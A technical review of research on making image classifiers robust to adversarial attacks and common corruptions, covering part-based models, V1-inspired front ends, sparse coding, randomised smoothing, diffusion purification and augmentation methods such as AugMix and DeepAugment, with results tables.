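The networks in the first two rows both have one normally trained layer followed by adversarially trained ones. Their robust accuracies differ by 34 points, and they differ only in which part was trained to fit the other. Resetting a layer does little damage in itself, since retraining the first layer adversarially brought robust accuracy back to 46.8%. But training the first layer last, on clean images, removed most of the robustness while raising clean accuracy by only 1.6 points. A normally trained first layer reduced robustness very little when the later layers were trained last, on attacked images.

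A layer's position still matters. Normal retraining of one layer at the start did more harm than normal retraining of the last four convolutional layers and the final classifier together. Later layers can also repair only so much. With nine normal layers frozen in front of them, they recovered only 17.5%, and with eleven or more they failed to learn at all. In a VGG, they failed to learn after only four frozen layers.

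Bakiskan's thesis offers a natural explanation. It measures the size of the perturbation relative to the signal after each layer. In a normally trained network, this ratio keeps growing, so the later layers receive an input the attack has already badly distorted. In an adversarially trained network, the early layers keep it low. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Bakiskan trained each network only once and used only PGD attacks.

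Block-by-block methods train the early layers first, then freeze them. If the local loss for these layers covers only clean images, later blocks can repair the resulting weakness only when few layers were trained this way. The early blocks would therefore need their own robust objective, such as a local version of adversarial training. Even that might not be enough, because the perturbation that most harms a block's temporary classifier may not be the one that most harms the finished network.

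The sixth row of the table is also relevant to Duan and Príncipe's argument that a loss at the output cannot properly control hidden layers. In that experiment, the last four convolutional layers and the classifier came from a normal network and stayed frozen, so the gradient of the final loss had to pass back through all of them to reach the layers being trained. Those layers still became robust enough to bring the whole network to 45.8%, within three points of full adversarial training.

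## Do components with assigned roles make image classifiers harder to fool?

With local training, each block can learn any features that lower its loss. Engineers can instead give a component a specific job, such as outlining the parts of an animal, imitating the visual cortex or removing noise from a photograph. Researchers have built classifiers around all three ideas and reported large gains in robustness to attack. Most of these gains depend on something added along with the component, usually extra labels, adversarial training or random noise.

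### Recognising an animal from its parts

*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2023) splits classification into two steps. First, a segmenter, a network that assigns every pixel to a category, marks the parts of the object, such as a dog's head, body, feet and tail. A tiny classifier then identifies the object from the resulting map alone. The design resembles a concept bottleneck, with the map of parts in place of attributes.

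They focused on two versions of the classifier. One shrinks the map of each part to a 4 by 4 grid. The other reduces each part to five numbers: a confidence score, the two coordinates of its centre, and its spread in height and width. Every step is differentiable, so the whole system trains end to end on

$$(1-c)\,L_{\text{class}} + c\,L_{\text{parts}}$$

where L<sub>parts</sub> compares the predicted map with a labelled one, pixel by pixel, and c sets the balance. In adversarial training, the attack targets only the classification loss, but the network learns from both losses on the altered image.

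They used three datasets. Part-ImageNet has 24,095 photographs in 11 broad classes, such as quadruped and reptile. They cut 29,728 images of people and vehicles out of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Their selection from PASCAL-Part has 3,662 photographs of aeroplanes, birds, cars, cats and dogs. The table compares the five-number version with a ResNet-50 of about the same size. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

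| Dataset | Training | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, robust | Part model, clean | Part model, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet | PGD | 74.7% | 37.7% | 86.5% | 39.2% |
| Part-ImageNet | TRADES | 90.6% | 7.7% | 90.8% | 24.1% |
| Cityscapes | PGD | 79.5% | 68.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| Cityscapes | TRADES | 96.7% | 52.5% | 97.1% | 63.0% |
| PASCAL-Part | PGD | 47.1% | 37.8% | 52.2% | 38.5% |
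| PASCAL-Part | TRADES | 80.2% | 12.6% | 88.5% | 29.5% |

With ordinary adversarial training, the part model gains mainly clean accuracy. In the TRADES rows, where Sitawarin and colleagues put little weight on stability to keep clean accuracy high, it gains mainly robustness. The 16-point gain on Part-ImageNet somewhat overstates the part model's advantage, because ResNet-50 could have reached 18.2% robust accuracy by giving up 1.9 points of clean accuracy. At a more balanced setting, where both models score about 85% on clean images, the part model is still much more robust, with 39.0% robust accuracy compared with 27.5% for ResNet-50.

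The attacks were also unusually thorough for a modular defence. The part models contain no random or non-differentiable steps that could make gradients unreliable for an attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues tried attacks that targeted the segmenter first and then the whole system, but none was more effective than AutoAttack.

### Most of the gain comes from the labels

The part model differs from ResNet-50 in both its structure and its labels. To separate their effects, Sitawarin and colleagues adversarially trained several variants on Part-ImageNet. All the part models in this table use the 4 by 4 grid except the one in the last row.

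| Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part model without part labels | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Part model with outlines of whole objects | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Part model with part labels | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| The same, but the classifier also sees the photograph | 82.6% | 38.7% |
| Part labels, but the classifier bypasses the map | 85.7% | 39.4% |

The structure alone adds about two points each to clean and robust accuracy. The part labels add another 8.7 points of clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. Simple outlines of whole objects provide most of that gain in clean accuracy.

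The most informative variant is in the last row, where the classifier reads the segmenter's internal features, so its decision doesn't have to depend on the predicted parts. It performs as well as the strict design. The part labels therefore seem to help mainly by giving the network a useful extra task during training. The structure may still matter a little, since accuracy fell when the classifier could see both the map and the photograph.

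The system needs few hand-made part labels, which take a lot of work to produce. Sitawarin and colleagues labelled a tenth of the images by hand and used a segmentation network to label the rest. The resulting part model had 84.9% clean accuracy and 39.8% robust accuracy.

Without adversarial training, the part models classified about 95% of clean images correctly and 0.0% under AutoAttack. The segmenter is a deep network too, and attacks reduced its pixel accuracy to below 10%. This counts against the conjecture by Li, Pan and colleagues that part labels would protect real networks as finer labels do in their theorem. Part labels might still help against perturbations smaller than the standard limit of 8/255, but at that limit they can't replace adversarial training.

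The part models were more accurate than ResNet-50 on images with common corruptions, even with ordinary training. Averaged over 15 corruptions of Part-ImageNet, the five-number version scored 85.8% and ResNet-50 scored 82.3%. The five-number version did better on every type, including fog (90.9% against 86.7%). Its accuracy on clean images was also about a point higher, which explains part of the difference.

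### A front end that imitates the visual cortex

Another approach assigns a role to the first stage of the network. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, compared 30 networks with recordings from macaque V1, the first cortical area to process vision. Networks whose features better predicted the neurons' responses tended to be more accurate under weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency* reports a similar correlation of 0.77 across 40 models. These correlations don't establish that resembling V1 makes a network robust, because adversarial training improves the match to V1, so the causation could run the other way.

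Dapello and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the first block of a standard network with a model of V1. The result, VOneNet, processes an image in three steps before the trained layers receive it:

1. Fixed filters look for stripes. Each one is a Gabor filter, a striped pattern that fades away from its centre. The 512 channels use orientations, stripe widths and sizes drawn from measurements of real neurons.
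2. Half of the channels imitate "simple cells" by setting negative responses to zero. The other half imitate "complex cells", which combine the responses a and b of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, giving √((a² + b²)/2). This value changes little when the stripes in the image shift slightly.
3. Each unit adds random noise with a variance equal to its response, because the firing of real neurons varies in about this way.

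The noise is typically larger than the signal. Dapello and colleagues scaled the average response to 0.324, the average number of spikes that a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds, and the standard deviation of the noise at that level is √0.324, or about 0.57. The network draws new noise for every image, both during training and in use. The layers after the front end learn by ordinary backpropagation on clean photographs.

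These are the ImageNet results. The attack column averages six attacks, and the corruption column averages all of ImageNet-C.

| Network | Clean | Attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| VOneNet with a ResNet-50 back end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

In tests with weak attacks, VOneNet appears to match adversarial training while losing much less clean accuracy. The larger of the two ℓ∞ limits in those tests was 1/255, a quarter of RobustBench's limit for ImageNet. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) reports that its own version of VOneNet had an accuracy of 1.2% under attack at 4/255.

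In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that Dapello and colleagues cited work on how to test defences properly but did not apply it in their evaluation. They did average the gradient over ten random runs at every step of the attack to account for the noise. The small perturbations were a more serious problem than masked gradients.

### How much of the gain comes from noise?

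When Dapello and colleagues removed the noise and retrained the network, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points to about 20.5%, only four points above an ordinary ResNet-50. Nearly nine tenths of the gain under attack therefore depends on the noise. Accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose slightly.

VOneNet's fixed filters and noise make each other more effective. Adding the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, without the fixed filters, produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement across attacks and corruptions.

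The noise confuses the attacker, but training with it also makes the network itself more robust. When Dapello and colleagues trained a network with noise and then switched the noise off for the attack, more than half of the robustness gain remained. Training with noise had evidently taught the later layers to tolerate disturbed features, much as augmentation teaches a network to tolerate altered images. The versions with and without noise predicted V1 responses about equally well, so a closer resemblance to the cortex can't explain their difference in robustness.

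Su and Kempe (2022), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether the V1 filters need to imitate a monkey's brain by replacing them with a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed set of filters derived from mathematics without neural recordings. They attacked small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at the standard limit of 8/255.

| First stage | Noise | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
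| V1 model | neuron-like | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| V1 model | none | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Wavelets | equal in every unit | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Wavelets | none | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | none | 58.1% | 31.5% |

At this limit, the V1 network does no better than guessing among ten classes. The wavelets give about twice its robust accuracy, with simpler noise and similar clean accuracy. However, they also need the noise, and adversarial training beats both. The V1 network scored 27.6% under AutoAttack, almost three times its accuracy under PGD, so AutoAttack can badly overestimate the robustness of networks that behave randomly.

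### Adding the retina

Piper and colleagues extended the front end to model the earlier stages of vision, the retina and the relay between the eye and the cortex. Their EVNet compares each point in the image with its surroundings, adjusts for overall brightness and local contrast, and adds noise before the V1 stage. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test | ResNet-50 | V1 stage | Retinal and V1 stages |
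|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| ℓ∞ attack, 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Noise | 29.2% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
| Blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Weather | 36.1% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| Digital | 49.5% | 52.2% | 53.5% |

The extra stage improves most results a little, but it leaves the network almost defenceless against attacks at 4/255 and lowers its accuracy in bad weather. The original VOneNet was already less accurate than ResNet-50 in fog, at 30.1% compared with 43.6%. The injected noise may partly explain this. Its standard deviation grows with the square root of the response, so if fog reduces a response to a quarter, the noise only halves, becoming twice as large relative to the signal. But EVNet normalises contrast before the V1 stage and still does badly in bad weather, so there must be other causes.

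EVNet's robustness also depends on noise. Removing the noise from the retinal stage lowered accuracy under weak attacks from 53.8% to 48.5%, even though Piper and colleagues increased the noise in the V1 stage to compensate. Removing the whole V1 stage lowered accuracy less, to 51.8%.

Data augmentation improves accuracy on corrupted images far more than either front end does. A plain ResNet-50 trained with PRIME, which applies random mixtures of image transformations, scored 52.6% on ImageNet-C, compared with 41.9% for EVNet without PRIME. Using both raised the score only to 53.2%. Similarly, *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that adding a V1 stage to a network trained on blurred images did not significantly change its performance. EVNet helped much more against attacks, raising the average accuracy of a PRIME-trained network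 from 14.3% to 30.7%.

### Noise shaped by the attack

The noise in VOneNet is independent from unit to unit, whereas real neurons often vary together. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether such correlations help, using small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. They recorded how attacks changed activity in the second layer and measured which units tended to change together. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest on clean images while adding random noise with the same pattern of correlations.

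Under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, with a perturbation limit of 0.10, accuracy was 54% with correlated noise, 37% with noise that matched only how much each unit varied, and 26% with the same amount of noise in every unit. The total amount of noise was equal in all three cases. Correlations helped even more with strong motion blur, raising accuracy from about 30% to 64%, while noise of equal size in every unit gave no benefit.

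In these experiments, Preble and colleagues shaped the noise using the same type and strength of change that they later tested. This gives the network information about the threat, as adversarial training does. Noise shaped by one gradient attack also worked against others, but noise shaped by one kind of corruption rarely helped with another. Correlations in the noise helped much less against Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so some of the apparent robustness may come from the noise disrupting the attacker's gradients.

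### Sparse coding throws information away

A front end can also weaken attacks without randomness. Bakiskan's thesis describes an early attempt that forced features towards a few fixed values. It was designed for simple images and was hard to extend to more complex ones. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021) then developed a version for CIFAR-10 in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*.

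This front end has a dictionary of small image patterns, learned without labels and then frozen. For each patch of the image, it computes a coefficient for each pattern that measures how well the two match. It keeps the 15 coefficients with the largest absolute values in each patch and sets the others to zero. It also sets to zero any remaining coefficient whose absolute value is below a threshold, and replaces the rest with fixed values that preserve only their signs. A decoder network turns the result into an array the size of the image. The decoder and the classifier train together on clean photographs.

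The threshold is based on the largest change that an attacker can cause. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, a coefficient for the pattern d can change by at most

$$\varepsilon \,\|d\|_1 = \varepsilon \sum_i |d_i|$$

The threshold is a multiple of the largest change an attacker can make to a coefficient. For example, if the largest change is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the attacker can reduce a coefficient of 0.9 only to 0.7. That is still above the threshold, so the output stays the same. But the attacker can raise a coefficient of 0.5 to 0.7, which switches that feature on. The attacker can therefore turn some features on or off but cannot reverse the sign of one.

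The table compares this front end with adversarially trained networks that use the same classifier. The ℓ∞ column gives the lower result of two white-box attacks.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.6 | ℓ1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 42.0% | 52.1% | 20.0% |
| TRADES | 75.2% | 42.9% | 51.4% | 21.2% |
| Sparse coding front end | 85.5% | 37.3% | 60.5% | 47.1% |

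If these figures are right, they are the best evidence here that a designed structure makes a classifier harder to fool. The network used no extra labels, injected noise or adversarial training, yet it came within six points of TRADES on ℓ∞ attacks and did better than TRADES on the other two types. The adversarially trained networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, which partly explains their weakness under ℓ1.

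This robustness is hard to measure, however, because the thresholds have no useful gradient. Bakiskan and colleagues replaced them with smooth approximations to compute the attack, and tried several variations. Increasing the number of random starting points from 10 to 100 had the largest effect, reducing accuracy from 44.8% to 34.9% in a version that kept only one coefficient per patch. Such a large drop suggests that the attack was still missing many errors, so better approximations or more attempts could well reduce accuracy further.

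### A guarantee from random noise

The robust accuracies reported so far are only upper bounds. Randomised smoothing gives a guaranteed lower bound. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every colour value, and the classifier gives the winning class to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

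$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. R is called the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat", the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between "cat" and everything else, at right angles to that movement. With 90% of the cloud on the cat side, its centre is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.3 would leave about 75% of the cloud on the cat side, and one of 0.64 would leave half. With a boundary of any other shape, overturning the vote would take a perturbation at least as large.

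In practice, the defender uses a cautiously low estimate of p, calculated from thousands of noisy copies. The guarantee then holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

### Denoise first, then classify

Ordinary classifiers do badly on images with this much noise. One solution is to train the classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman et al., 2020) instead puts a separately trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The theorem makes no assumptions about what happens inside a classifier, so it still applies when the denoiser and classifier are treated as one. The defender only has to measure how often the pair gives the same answer.

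*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined an off-the-shelf diffusion model, used as the denoiser, with a standard high-accuracy classifier, and retrained neither. A single denoising step was enough. On ImageNet, the system had a certified accuracy of 71% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, meaning it classified 71% of the test images correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation within that radius would change the prediction. This was 14 percentage points higher than any earlier method and 30 points higher than *Denoised Smoothing*. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was about 54%.

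These perturbations are so small that one of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph, changes each value by about a third of one brightness step. RobustBench's ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows perturbations up to 6.1 in ℓ2 length. The 71% is therefore not comparable with the 59.7% that RobustBench's leading ImageNet model scores under ℓ∞ attacks, although, unlike that score, it is guaranteed.

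The random noise makes the guarantee possible, and the diffusion model keeps the classifier accurate despite the noise because it has learned what photographs look like. The 30-point improvement came from using a better denoiser and a better classifier in the same basic structure. Engineers can replace either part without retraining the other because the two are trained separately. The guarantee doesn't require separate training and would apply equally to a single network trained end to end on noisy images.

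### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

Diffusion purification uses a similar generative model but offers no such guarantee. In DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, the defender adds enough noise to an image to drown out a possible adversarial perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise over many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. DiffPure did well in its first tests. On CIFAR-10, with a medium-sized WideResNet as the classifier, it had 70.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 without adversarial training.

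Such a system is difficult to attack because the attacker has to pass gradients back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, and because the random noise is different each time. Nie and colleagues saved memory by approximating the gradients. In 2023 Lee and Kim tested the same defence with PGD, using gradients computed through a shorter denoising process and averaged over many random runs. Robust accuracy fell to 46.8%, far below that of the best adversarially trained networks. They also found that PGD was a stronger test of purifiers than AutoAttack, as Su and Kempe had found for the noisy V1 model. A purifier's AutoAttack score therefore needs checking with a well-tuned PGD attack.

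Two studies from 2025 question whether purification removes adversarial perturbations. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the random numbers that the purifier would use, much of the robustness disappeared. They concluded that the robustness came mainly from randomness, which keeps the attacker from finding a reliable direction for the attack. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argued that an attack can steer the diffusion model to produce images the classifier gets wrong. They also traced some earlier high scores to errors in the gradient calculations and to tests that purified each attacked image only once. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one draw of the noise that leaves it misclassified. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies helped, but they designed a stronger attack that defeated the vote too.

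## Why do blur and weather break image classifiers, and does augmentation cure it?

VOneNet does better than an ordinary network under weak attacks but worse in fog, and adversarial training often has the same effects. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain this pattern with spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness changes across an image.

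### What each corruption does to an image

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Wide stripes (low frequencies) make up gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while narrow stripes (high frequencies) make up sharp edges, fur and grain. Most of a photograph's signal strength is in the low frequencies.

Blur removes mostly high frequencies, because it replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. If it averages four pixels in a row, stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep 98% of their contrast, and stripes that repeat every eight pixels keep 65%. Stripes that repeat every four pixels vanish, because each average covers one full cycle of light and dark.

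Contrast loss moves every pixel x towards the image's mean brightness m. If a share c of the contrast remains, the new pixel and the change are

$$C(x) = m + c\,(x-m), \qquad C(x) - x = -(1-c)(x-m)$$

Lowering a photograph's contrast amounts to adding a faint negative of it, so the change has the same mix of frequencies as the photograph, mostly low ones. Fog also lowers contrast, and it adds a pale veil that varies slowly across the image. Snow adds both high-frequency detail, from the small bright flakes, and a low-frequency whitening of the whole image. Random noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it has a much larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does.

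Yin and colleagues studied CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10. They subtracted each clean image from its corrupted copy and averaged the strength of the difference at each frequency. Noise and many kinds of blur changed relatively high frequencies, while fog and contrast loss changed low ones.

### Networks can classify from either end of the spectrum

In another experiment, they trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. With only the lowest frequencies left, the images looked like blobs of colour, yet accuracy was above 30%. With only high frequencies left, people could barely see anything in the images, but accuracy was about 50%. Both ends of the spectrum help predict the label, so minimising the loss on clean photographs does not favour the frequencies that bad weather leaves intact. This fits the weak claim about end-to-end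 training.

Yin and colleagues added one striped pattern at a time to the CIFAR-10 test images to find out which frequencies ordinary networks depend on. An ordinary WideResNet made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained with Gaussian augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, and an adversarially trained network were both far more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. Under noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

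The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test also includes them.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
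| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average, all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy by about 25 points under shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in low light, but lowered it by 18 points in fog and about 25 under low contrast. The results for blur are mixed, since neither method helped with motion blur. AutoAugment improved accuracy on all but one of the corruptions, so it is possible to gain robustness to noise without losing accuracy in fog.

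Average accuracy can hide such losses. Adversarial training raised the average by 3.7 points but worsened the mCE to 108, from 100 for the ordinary network, which replaces AlexNet as the reference here. The mCE measures proportional changes in error, so new mistakes on easy corruptions count heavily. Under increased brightness, for example, adversarial training raised the error from 5% to 13%.

### A test of the frequency account, and a failure

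Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training change more than a network's use of frequencies, so Yin and colleagues tested frequency separately by putting fixed filters in front of ordinarily trained ImageNet networks. A filter that removed high frequencies raised accuracy under defocus blur from 50.2% to 58.0% but lowered it in fog from 57.2% to 40.3%. Removing low frequencies instead lowered accuracy under blur to 44.1% and raised it in fog to 64.6%, even though clean accuracy fell by about a point. This is good causal evidence, since the networks differed only in the frequencies they received. On CIFAR-10, however, removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on every corruption.

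Yin and colleagues also trained on images with added low-frequency noise, which was random but had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because so much of the content of photographs is at low frequencies. Another possible reason is that the average strengths leave out how the stripes line up, and a veil of fog looks quite different from random blotches. The frequency account is therefore more useful for predicting where noise training will fail than for working out how to prepare a network for fog.

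### Choosing a smaller attack

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that standard ℓ∞ adversarial training can greatly lower accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and low contrast. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, object that such comparisons reuse networks trained to resist large perturbations. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a range of perturbation limits. With an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, average accuracy on corrupted images was 82.7%, compared with 73.8% at the usual limit of 8/255 and 74.6% for an ordinary network.

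The best results came from ℓ2 attacks:

| ℓ2 limit in training | Average | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 47.1% | 83.8% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 59.6% | 84.5% | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 87.1% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.0 | 73.7% | 78.4% | 78.6% | 54.1% | 44.0% |

The average was best at a limit of 0.1, a fifth of RobustBench's ℓ2 limit, so a network chosen for its resistance to attack is a poor choice for bad weather. But accuracy on fog and low contrast fell at every limit, even the smallest, so tuning the limit reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. The overall gain also nearly disappeared on larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes, accuracy rose only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

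Adversarial training on such tiny perturbations helps even though common corruptions change an image about ten times as much. Kireev and colleagues compared it with Gaussian augmentation at a single noise level. In thousands of dimensions, random noise of a fixed strength almost always has nearly the same length, so the network trains on one size of change and can overfit to it. Its loss was lowest near the training noise level and higher for weaker noise. Leaving half of each batch clean largely fixed this, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training does not have this problem, because it covers every perturbation up to the size limit.

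A small change in structure also helped with fog. AdvProp trains on clean and attacked images but uses separate normalisation layers for each. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, it kept 88.2% accuracy in fog and averaged 82.9%, although it handled noise less well than ℓ2 training did.

### AugMix: varied changes that stay close to the original

Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, took the idea of varied augmentation further. For each training photograph, AugMix does the following:

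1. Build three chains, each with one to three random operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Apply each chain separately to the original photograph.
3. Blend the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend that mixture with the original, again using a random weight.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to make a second altered copy.
6. Run the network on the original and both copies, and train it on the loss below.

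Suppose the weights in step 3 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and step 4 gives the original a weight of 0.4. The final image is then 40% original, and the three chains contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. A long chain of operations can make a photograph unrecognisable. Blending lets the training images vary widely while staying close to real photographs.

Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the class probabilities that the network gives the original and the two copies, and M for their average. The loss is

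$$L(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\Big]$$

The part in brackets, divided by three, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when all three predictions agree, and λ sets its weight. It plays the same role as the stability term in TRADES, and the gradient still passes through every layer, but the changes are random instead of worst-case, so training does not have to run an attack.

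To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues excluded operations that add noise or blur, or that change contrast, brightness, colour or sharpness. AugMix still reduced a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Their baseline was slightly worse than the ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7%. Corruption error fell for all 15 corruptions, including from 79% to 58% for low contrast and from 75% to 67% for fog.

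Each part of the method reduced error. On CIFAR-10-C, a WideResNet's error fell from 26.9% with standard training to 17.0% with random chains of operations, 13.1% with blending as well, and 11.2% with the full loss. But adding Mixup, which blends photographs of different objects, raised the error to 13.3%.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) supports keeping augmented images close to the originals. Augmentations that produced at least some images near the originals improved overall robustness, while StyleAug, which produced none, did not. But closeness can't be the only thing that matters. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested training on ordinary photographs together with copies repainted in the style of artworks. This reduced the mCE to 73.3%, and adding AugMix brought it down to 64.9%.

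### DeepAugment: distortions from a damaged network

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which alters training photographs by passing them through neural networks built to compress or enlarge images. It first damages these networks at random, for example by setting some of their weights to zero or reversing their signs. The altered photographs still show the same objects, but with strange textures and colours. The classifier then trains on both the clean and altered photographs.

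DeepAugment, which uses a neural network to alter training images, reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 60.4%. Adding AugMix reduced it to 53.6%, a better result than that of a larger model pretrained on about a thousand times as many labelled images. The network that alters the images doesn't need to be trained, since randomly built ones also produced useful distortions.

### Do the gains carry over to new distortions?

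Training a network on a corruption is an easy way to make it robust to that corruption. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that networks trained on one type of distorted image consistently beat people on that type but did very badly on others. Even training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not make networks robust to uniform noise, or vice versa.

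Training on many distortions works better, especially if some resemble the distortion used in testing. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of their corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy under shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, because other kinds of noise remained in the training set. Accuracy in fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, although it had less room to improve.

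Even after AugMix and similar methods remove the operations that match the test corruptions by name, some of the remaining operations may have a similar effect. According to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) found that some augmentations had worked well only because they resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions.

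Mintun and colleagues also created ImageNet-C̄, a set of corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. In *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), AugMix improved mCE from 76.7% to 72.8% on ImageNet-C and from 79.4% to 74.8% on ImageNet-C̄. If AugMix worked only because its augmentations resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, the gain on ImageNet-C̄ should have been much smaller. But this version of AugMix gained far less on ImageNet-C than the original did, so the comparison only partly settles the question.

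Augmentation also helps in tests on real images, within limits. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. On paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects, DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error from 63.9% to 53.2%.

Augmentation helped less when the scenes themselves changed. The same team trained networks to recognise types of business from photographs of North American shopfronts. Error was 27.2% on new photographs from that region and 56.7% on photographs from France. AugMix reduced the French error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Changing textures and angles did not prepare these networks for a different style of building.

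### When training data already contain fog and blur

ImageNet-C's corruptions were new to networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs. But models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of web images, many of them blurry, snowy or badly compressed. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of this kind, and easily found images similar to ImageNet-C's. They also found that modern models' scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off. A high score could now mean that a model is robust to new corruptions, or that its training data included these ones.

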